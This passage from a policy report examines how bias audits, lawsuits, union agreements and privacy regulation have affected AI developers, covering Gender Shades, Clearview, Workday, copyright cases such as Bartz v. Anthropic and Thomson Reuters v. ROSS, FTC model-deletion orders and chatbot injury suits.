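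| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34 points | 4 points |

None of this was visible in the overall scores, where Microsoft's program was right nearly 94% of the time. On the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types, Microsoft's error rate was 23.8% for darker women and zero for every other group. This counts against photo quality as the explanation, although the European portraits did tend to be better.

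The way the researchers released the results probably helped. They sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, before naming them publicly, much as security researchers report a software flaw. When they published in February 2018, each company could see how it compared with its rivals. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

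There is fairly good evidence that the audit caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. The repeat test also added Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. Nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they might also have been improving from a worse start. But their 2018 error rates were much closer to those of the audited companies before the audit than after it.

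IBM and Microsoft attributed the improvement largely to better training data. If that is right, the audit reached the fourth step of the scale, although outsiders never learned exactly what the companies had changed. The companies' own figures also needed checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while the researchers measured 16.97%, because IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence.

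### How far the effect spread

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) checked whether companies had fixed the wider problem or only the part the researchers had publicised. In October 2019 they tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no one had audited before, on photographs of 80 celebrities. They also gave the programs other tasks, including guessing a person's age to within eight years.

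| Gap between best and worst groups | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying gender | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Guessing age | 29.5 points | 29.1 points | 11.2 points |

The audit seems to have had the same effect again on Amazon's results for gender. Amazon's program did badly in August 2018, the researchers published that result, and Amazon then released a new version, which cut the gap from 31 points to less than one. The two tests used different photographs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain so large a fall, because Clarifai still had a gap of 19 points in the second test.

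Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap on the task that the researchers had publicised, but still had a gap of nearly 30 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what outsiders have tested. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found gaps across the industry. Many of the 189 programs it tested were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or African American people than two white people.

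Pressure over bias also gave IBM a reason to collect more pictures of people. To make its data more diverse, the company compiled a set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

Few audits have had even this much effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined 341 academic audits along with work by journalists, regulators and others, and concluded that product changes, new policies and similar results were "fairly uncommon". It helped *Gender Shades* that the task had a right answer, the companies were rivals, and anybody could use their programs. Researchers couldn't have tested hiring software in the same way. Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020), in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*, found that none of the popular vendors they looked at gave the public access to its algorithms or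 explained in any detail how it dealt with bias.

### Halted sales, city bans and Clearview

More accurate face recognition did little to satisfy people who opposed any police use of it, but the audit gave them evidence. Civil-rights groups cited the audit, as did Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling the technology to the police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. This is the sort of indirect effect that McCann looks for and Rosenberg doubts. It is easier to see here than in most cases because the campaigners named the study.

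The companies gave way in June 2020, during the US protests for racial equality. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until Congress regulated it. In June 2022 Microsoft also announced that it would retire its tools for inferring a person's gender, age or emotions from a photograph, including the gender classifier that *Gender Shades* had led it to improve.

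The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than the audit, which was already two years old. All three companies also had many other products to sell. Apart from IBM's withdrawal and Microsoft's retired tools, the concessions limited who could buy the technology, so they belong on the second step.

Cities also restricted use. In May 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco to ban its agencies from using face recognition, the first such ban in an American city. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans too. San Francisco's ban has since weakened. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the police had evaded it by having others run searches for them, and that year voters passed a measure that lets the police adopt new surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

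New York had a similar problem with Clearview AI, a company that collected photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them. City agencies had internal rules against using it. In 2024 a fire marshal ran a Clearview search for the police to identify a student protester, and a judge later threw out the case against the student. A rule on use has to be enforced for as long as the system exists, which is a good reason for campaigners to want changes in development.

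Face recognition is Clearview's whole business, and it has resisted much harder than IBM or Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. The court rejected Clearview's argument that the law didn't apply to a company in New York. A settlement in May 2022 bars Clearview from selling access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country, and to the Illinois police for five years. Clearview kept the database and could still sell access to police elsewhere. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave people in the database a claim on 23% of the company's value, so those who had objected to the database now had a financial interest in its success. The settlement took this form because Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment.

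Regulators abroad have had mixed results. Clearview left Canada in July 2020 while privacy commissioners were investigating it. According to Pi and colleagues, French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it a total of €95.7 million, most of which it has avoided paying because it has no office or assets in Europe. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives.

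### Care hours in Arkansas

Lawsuits against governments have sometimes brought the design of a system under scrutiny. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid would get, and in 2016 nearly half of them faced severe cuts. Officials said the algorithm was more objective than human assessors and pointed to people whose hours had gone up. Legal aid lawyers sued, and discovery revealed that it assigned too few hours and ignored some medical conditions.

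A federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, and a lawsuit in state court then invalidated the algorithm. Arkansas replaced it with another algorithm in 2019. In a 2023 settlement, the state agreed to pay damages and explain any future cuts in detail. The case is on the third step because the patients got a different system, but it took seven years.

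The lawyers argued that people had no fair way to contest a decision they couldn't understand, so they did not have to prove that a better algorithm was possible. Teachers in Houston made the same argument when their union sued over a secret formula for rating them. This argument works well against public bodies, which owe people due process. A private AI company has no such constitutional duty, so its critics have to rely on other laws.

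### The case against Workday

In the most important lawsuit over biased hiring software, a job applicant named Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools illegally discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed him to argue that it had acted as the employers' agent. If that argument succeeds, rejected applicants will be able to hold a system's maker responsible, as well as the businesses that use it.

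In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that Mobley met a lenient standard by alleging a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday objected that the group could include millions of people. The judge replied, as quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Employers usually try to break up such a group after discovery, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the court then examines the evidence much more closely.

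Workday lost two further rulings in 2026. In June, the judge allowed the claims under California law to continue because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. She had also ruled that applicants could use federal age discrimination law to challenge a practice that disproportionately harms older people, even if nobody intended it to. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that decision before the case ended, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

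The harder stage has now begun. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which include:

- There is no evidence that Workday's AI scored most of the people who joined.
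- Two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on.
- Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.
- The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

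The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. These arguments come from one side, and the third is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. But they show how hard it is to trace harm through a product that more than 11,500 organisations each use differently. There is no public sign yet that the case has changed how Workday trains its models, so for now the case belongs on the first step.

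### What unions have won

Unions have won some of the most detailed rules on AI, but they bargain with employers, few of which make the models. The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September 2023 against studios including Disney and Netflix. Under the resulting agreement, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated.

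The writers won much less on training. The agreement only preserves the guild's right to argue later that using its members' scripts to train AI is prohibited. It doesn't stop a studio from licensing scripts to an AI company, or an AI company from copying them. OpenAI and Google didn't sign the agreement, so it could not bind them.

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, also struck in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. Studios must get the performer's consent and pay for the use. They must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person. The union's 2025 agreement with video-game companies also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

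The replica clauses come closest to limiting development. Making a convincing copy of an actor can require recording that actor and training a model on the recordings, so an actor who refuses consent may stop anyone from building the copy under the contract. Equity, the British actors' union, tried to use the same leverage collectively when it balloted members in December 2025 over digital scanning on set. If enough performers refuse to be scanned, a studio lacks the data to copy them. But a general video model learns from so many films and clips that its developer can do without any particular actor.

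The Houston teachers' settlement was narrower still. The school district agreed in 2017 not to fire teachers over scores they had no way to challenge, but it could keep the formula and use it for other purposes. These unions generally limited what employers could do to their members with AI, as one would expect from a labour contract. Google employees got further in 2018, when they pushed the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, but that too was a decision about use.

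### Why frontier models may be harder to change

Companies fixed their gender classifiers partly because the fix improved their products. The audited programs' total error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, conceding cost the companies very little and may even have been profitable. The same would be true if a campaign asked a company to make a frontier model work better in African languages, but not if it asked the company to delay its next model or make it smaller.

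Frontier models are also harder to repair because they are large and general. Researchers could test a gender classifier on four groups of people and publish one table. A frontier model does thousands of things, including writing code and giving medical advice, so if companies fix only what outsiders have tested, most of its faults will remain. When it causes harm, the developer can argue, as Workday did, that customers chose how to set it up and use it. Teachers' grades could replace Britain's exam algorithm, but a frontier model seldom has a ready substitute, so neither the company nor its customers can easily give it up.

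Some differences between frontier AI and the earlier cases favour campaigners. Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions, whereas Mobley needed a lawsuit and years of discovery to learn about hiring software. A correction to a frontier model can also reach millions of users at once, just as the new face programs reached every product built on them.

However, a company can make such a correction through post-training alone. That may be enough for many complaints about bias, but it doesn't help people who object to the company taking their data in the first place.

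## Whether copyright and privacy cases change what models are trained on

Copyright and privacy cases have changed where AI companies get some of their data, but there is little sign that they have made any large company train less. American judges have objected more to how companies obtained books than to how they used them, and European regulators have mostly delayed training on people's posts. The cases have had less effect than one might expect, given that rights holders can sue before a model has hurt anyone and judges can order infringing copies destroyed.

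### The four fair use factors

A company that trains a model on a book has to copy it, usually several times. In the United States that infringes copyright unless the owner agreed or the copying was fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. **Purpose.** Commercial copying counts against the defendant. Copying for a purpose unlike that of the original, which judges call "transformative", counts in the defendant's favour.
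2. **Nature of the work.** Novels and songs get more protection than dry or factual writing.
3. **Amount.** The judge asks how much the defendant copied, and whether the purpose required that much.
4. **Market.** The judge asks whether the copying harms sales of the work, or sales of licences that its owner could reasonably expect to make.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors, but purpose and market usually decide the case. AI companies rely heavily on a 2015 appeals ruling that let Google scan millions of whole books, because people used the scans to find books and not to read them for free. They say that training also takes something other than the text itself, namely patterns of language. Rights holders reply that nobody could use Google's index to write a rival book.

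### Two Californian rulings in one week

Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. The writers who sued had complained that the model would produce competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write.

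Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with a language model can produce enough books to flood the market, which a child who learns to write cannot do. He thought this "market dilution" would often defeat a claim of fair use. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised the point and offered no useful evidence for it, so Meta won. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries after looking into licences, and Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training, instead of treating them as a separate wrong.

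Chhabria rejected the argument that a ruling for authors would stop the technology. If companies need the books as badly as they claim, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it".

Both companies won on training itself. A developer reading the two opinions would mainly learn to buy a copy first.

### The first appeals ruling

The first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system is fair use ruled against the developer. The case concerned Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*.

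ROSS therefore hired a contractor, whose staff wrote about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the staff graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The staff used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS trained its program on the memos so that it could pick out useful passages from some ten million opinions, and the program never showed users a headnote.

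Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, reversed his earlier decision to send the dispute to a jury and held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He thought the nature of the headnotes and the amount that reached users favoured ROSS, but he gave more weight to the purpose of ROSS's use and its effect on the market, which went against ROSS.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her reasoning went roughly as follows:

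- The headnotes were original, because editors chose which points to cover and how to put them. Copyright requires only a small creative spark.
- ROSS used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw does, which is helping lawyers find the law. Training was an "intermediate step" towards a rival product and "minimally transformative at best", in the words that TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes.
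- ROSS meant to take Westlaw's customers. It advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.
- ROSS also harmed a second market. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI search on them.

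The last point conflicts with both Californian rulings. Alsup and Chhabria each refused to count lost licence fees for training. Chhabria explained that the argument is circular, since an owner can charge for a licence only if the law already requires one. If other appeals courts follow the Third Circuit, every licence an AI company signs will become evidence that it should have paid for the rest of its data, so a cautious company might sign fewer licences.

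Montgomery-Reeves stressed that the program "was not a generative AI", meaning that it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. People disagree about how much this limits the ruling. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of writers who favour wide access to knowledge, had filed a brief supporting ROSS. In its response to the decision, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the group complains that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote has to state a point of law accurately, normally in no more than 800 characters and in language close to the court's, so the merger argument has some merit. On this view, the court erred before it reached fair use, because there was little for ROSS to infringe.

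The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, drew the opposite lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). It argued that training is a step towards a commercial product at every AI company, and that many kinds of data now have a licensing market. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reach to be tested almost immediately.

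The ruling probably helps newspapers more than novelists. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news serves a purpose close to a newspaper's, just as ROSS's product served a purpose close to Westlaw's. A general-purpose model is harder to call a substitute for a particular novel, unless a court accepts Chhabria's theory of dilution.

ROSS had closed years earlier. In December 2020, seven months after Thomson Reuters sued, it announced that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. So litigation ended the company's AI development long before any judge ruled on the merits, but ROSS was a small start-up that depended on its next round of funding.

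### What Anthropic paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, and in August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Several people have since appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

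The settlement covers 482,460 works that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. That is far fewer than the seven million copies, partly because the collections held many duplicates. The class also excluded books that had no standard catalogue number or whose owners had not registered the copyright by certain deadlines. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the eligible works.

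US copyright law lets owners of registered works seek statutory damages for each work without proving their losses. A jury can choose any amount within the legal range, so the possible totals varied widely.

| Outcome | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
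| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The maximum damages for wilful infringement were more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total spending in 2025, while the settlement equalled about two months of that spending. Suppose the authors were sure to win and a jury could choose only the minimum or the wilful maximum. A 1.6% chance of the maximum would then make the expected damages $1.5 billion, the same as the settlement. In reality Anthropic might have won, and the judge noted that courts have worried about whether huge statutory awards to large classes are constitutional. But few companies would risk a trial on those terms to defend a collection of pirated files.

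Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies of the authors' works, but it doesn't have to change any model. One objector asked for AI models to be deleted and another for training on scanned books to end. The judge refused both requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. She relied on Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released language models had either pirate collection in its training data. That statement doesn't cover research models that stayed inside the company.

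The authors gave up only claims about past copying. They can still sue over what the models write, or over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. The settlement therefore gave Anthropic no licence for future training and set no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out.

The destruction of a dataset puts this case on the fourth step of the scale, but there is little reason to think the lawsuit changed what Anthropic's models were trained on. The company hired a former head of partnerships from Google's book-scanning project to acquire books in February 2024, and the authors didn't sue until August. However, according to Alsup's ruling, legal concerns had made Anthropic less keen to train on pirated books, and authors had been suing its rivals since 2023. Those earlier suits, or just the knowledge that piracy is illegal,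 may have done more to change the data than the $1.5 billion case.

Buying the books would also have been cheap. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of every work in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million.

### The New York Times case and demands to destroy models

The most important pending case is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Times and other news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. Damages would total $8.1 billion at $750 per work, or $1.6 trillion at the maximum for wilful infringement, but the publishers would first have to prove infringement and show that every work qualified.

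At the start of November 2026, both sides were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which would decide questions of law without a trial. Microsoft has asked the judge to hold that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

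Civil society is split over this case. On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that support fair use. The groups that filed them include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the American Library Association and the American Council of the Blind, as well as technology trade groups and an investment firm. OpenAI chose the extracts and left out any brief on the publishers' side, so the list doesn't show how opinion is divided overall. But it shows that many groups that might be expected to oppose large companies prefer broad fair use to strong copyright. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks the training was probably lawful, but that ChatGPT probably breaks the law when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in answers.

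The US government has also taken OpenAI's side. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, the Justice Department told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. Rosenberg would see this as a warning for the publishers, since he argues that courts seldom carry through large changes that the other branches oppose. Copyright is a partial exception, because an owner who wins a money judgment can collect it without the president's help.

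In its original complaint, the Times sought money and the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its work. Destroying them would be a change at the fourth step. The judge will consider that request only if the publishers win.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 because they hadn't shown a harm that money couldn't repair. The publishers had already got Anthropic to agree to maintain the filters that stop its chatbot from reproducing lyrics, but training continued.

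In November 2025 a regional court in Munich went further, ruling for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a dispute with OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing them. OpenAI could appeal. If higher courts uphold the reasoning, a rights holder could bring a claim over a finished model itself, at least where it can show that the model memorised the work. Developers might respond by changing how they train models, for instance by removing duplicate texts from the training data that make memorisation more likely.

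### Model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission has secured the destruction of several companies' models, but none of them was a frontier model.

| Year | Company | Where the data came from | What the company had to destroy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook profiles gathered through a personality quiz | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Photographs that people stored in its app | Face recognition models trained on them |
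| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Children who used its diet app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built on it |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Pictures of shoppers in its pharmacies | The pictures and any models built on them |

The logic is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. A fine alone would have let Everalbum keep its models. These were relatively easy cases, though, because Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and the other companies could carry on their main business without the models.

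Such an order would be much harder to justify against a company like OpenAI. Everalbum's models depended on its users' photographs, whereas any one person's data is a tiny part of what a frontier model learns from. Engineers can't yet reliably remove that part from a finished model, so the choice is usually to keep the whole model or retrain it. A judge who weighed the hardship to millions of users would probably prefer some other remedy.

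Even a successful order might set a large developer back less than it appears to. If Denain and Wu are right that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, the company would have to repeat only a small part of that computing. It would keep its methods and the lessons of its experiments. The delay could still hurt the company badly, since rivals would move ahead in the meantime. An order that also covered newer models trained on the old one's output would be a greater danger.

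The Commission has been investigating OpenAI since 2023 but has not announced an order of this kind, and it has become less willing to restrain AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier settlement with Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools, citing the government's plan to promote AI.

### How long Europe's pauses lasted

European privacy law gives people rights over information about themselves, even if they published it, so regulators there can question training that doesn't infringe copyright. In three prominent cases, regulators made companies stop something they were doing.

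| Company | What stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, in Italy | All access to ChatGPT | Four weeks, from 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
| Meta | Training on the public posts of adults in the European Union | Eleven and a half months, from 14 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 |
| X | Training its Grok models on EU users' posts gathered from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | From 8 August 2024, and permanently for those posts |

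Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it without replacing the model. It added a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form on which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The block affected use of the model. The form could change future training data, but only for people who knew about it and filled it in.

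Meta's pause was the longest. The company had planned to start training on Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it in Europe. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion that a company's "legitimate interest" could justify training on personal data under certain conditions, and that regulators could in some cases order a model erased. Meta announced the following April that it would go ahead, notifying users and giving them a form to object. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused four days before training began.

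The complaints almost certainly caused this delay, since Meta had already published its starting date. Meta lost one source of data for a year, but it trained its models on others and released Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 during the delay.

X gave up less data, but did so permanently. It had switched on a setting that let it train on users' posts by default, and the Irish regulator took it to court. X suspended its use of the disputed posts, which covered about twelve weeks, and made that commitment permanent four weeks later. As publicly announced, the commitment did not require X to withdraw any model already trained on them. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's wider use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which suggests that the 2024 case had not ended the practice.

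### The same training on different data

These cases suggest that legal pressure changes where developers get their training data. Anthropic moved from pirated books to bought ones, and Meta trained on other material during the year it waited to use Europeans' posts. None of these cases is known to have made a frontier developer cancel a training run or build a smaller model.

The largest AI companies could also afford to license training material. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, the German publisher Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. The Journal valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or a thousandth of what OpenAI has committed to computing power for 2026. Microsoft offered $5,000 per title to use some HarperCollins books for three years. At that price,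 all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion, a serious but affordable expense for the largest companies.

Lawsuits are only part of the reason for these deals. The Associated Press and Axel Springer signed before the Times sued. Licences also give AI companies things that fair use can't, such as articles behind a paywall, clean archives and permission to show current news in a chatbot's answers. Still, the Times had been negotiating with OpenAI for months before it sued, and publishers have more bargaining power when AI companies that refuse a deal risk billions in damages.

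There is some evidence that training data has become scarcer. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project that audits training data, found that many websites had recently added instructions telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The restrictions covered about 5% of the text in one widely used collection and more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. Such instructions work only if crawlers obey them. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, and according to Mills they allege that it got around technical barriers on their sites. A developer that respects the barriers may turn to synthetic data, as Yew and Judge describe, and train just as much.

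A company that can pay $1.5 billion for past copying can pay for licences, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. If courts require licences for everything, small developers are the most likely to train less, and ROSS is already an example.

### What ruling would settle it

An appeals court would have to rule on a generative model whose developer lawfully obtained the works but had no licence to train on them. The Third Circuit case did not involve such a model, and the two Californian rulings don't bind other courts. An appeal in the New York case could produce that ruling.

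If the court finds fair use, copyright will affect how companies acquire data and what their models reproduce, but it will not restrict training itself. If the court finds infringement and awards money, companies will probably buy licences and continue training, as Chhabria expected. Only a finding of infringement together with an order to destroy a model, or to stop training without permission, would threaten training, and even then a company could try to buy licences from the copyright owners.

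The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2001 in *New York Times v. Tasini*, in which freelance writers had sued the paper for putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The writers won, but the justices wrote that an injunction need not follow and suggested that the two sides could agree on payment. The Times then began removing freelancers' articles from the databases. It could delete articles individually, but OpenAI would probably have to train a new model to remove the effect of an article.

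## Whether injury and public-safety lawsuits change how models are built and tested

Lawsuits over injuries have probably sped up changes in how chatbots treat children and people in distress. There is much less evidence that they have changed how companies train and test new models. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI could change that, because it concerns tests on unreleased models.

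### The arithmetic of deterrence

American courts make manufacturers pay for injuries partly to encourage them to prevent future ones. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the aim was to put the cost of injuries on manufacturers so that they would design safer products.

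A company that cares only about money will take a precaution when

cost of the precaution < harm it prevents × chance of having to pay for that harm.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, could prevent $80 million of harm by spending $30 million on extra testing and retraining. The public would be better off. The table shows whether Larkfield would be too, using illustrative figures and assuming it can earn 15% a year on money it hasn't yet paid out.

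| What Larkfield expects without the precaution | Cost to Larkfield in today's money | Does the precaution pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To pay for all the harm at once | $80 million | Yes |
| A 50% chance of paying at once | $40 million | Yes |
| A 50% chance of paying in five years | $20 million | No |
| A 25% chance of paying in five years | $10 million | No |

Delay matters because $20 million invested at 15% a year doubles in about five years. AI companies also release several generations of models in that time, so a verdict may come long after the company has retired the model the lawsuit concerns.

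A company's chance of having to pay damages depends heavily on proof. The claimant normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 people would have died without a chatbot, and 120 die with it. The chatbot caused 20 deaths, but any one of the 120 has only a one-in-six chance of being among them, so every family would lose on statistics alone. Families suing over chatbots usually have better evidence than statistics, because they can show the court what the chatbot wrote. The company can still blame earlier illness or other influences.

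Very large harms weaken the incentive further, since a company can't lose more than it has. If Larkfield has $2 billion in assets and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion but Larkfield's expected loss is only $2 million, so it would turn down a $5 million precaution that removed the risk. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after smaller accidents is meant to close the gap between the expected harm and the company's expected loss.

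The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the exposure of internal documents, all of which can hurt a company even if it wins in court. Even so, lawsuits give companies more reason to take cheap precautions than expensive ones. Delaying its next model by six months would cost Larkfield $2 billion, so avoiding damages would justify the delay only if it prevented more than $2 billion of harm that Larkfield was certain to pay for.

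### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character (Fortune, 2026). Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, their former employer.

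Her lawyers treated the app as a defective product. A design-defect claim alleges a fault in the design shared by every copy of a product, such as a car's fuel tank being placed where a collision will rupture it. Lawyers had already sued social media companies this way over features such as endless scrolling, because it is hard to hold a platform responsible for other people's posts. In a chatbot, the alleged defect could be anything from a missing age check to the training that taught it to talk like a devoted friend.

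The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 she let most of it proceed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, the court treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than its ideas or expression. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, describes that question as still open. The two accounts are compatible because Conway decided only that the theory was good enough to continue, assuming, as judges do at this stage, that the claimant's allegations were true.

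The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it, according to Value the Markets' *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The free-speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analyzed the speech question only briefly, although the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop Character.AI, which should matter to any company whose models or engineers end up in another company's product.

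Whether courts treat chatbot output as protected speech could matter a great deal for post-training. If they do, an order to retrain a model begins to resemble an order to rewrite a newspaper. Judges would probably find it easier to uphold orders requiring age checks or pre-release tests.

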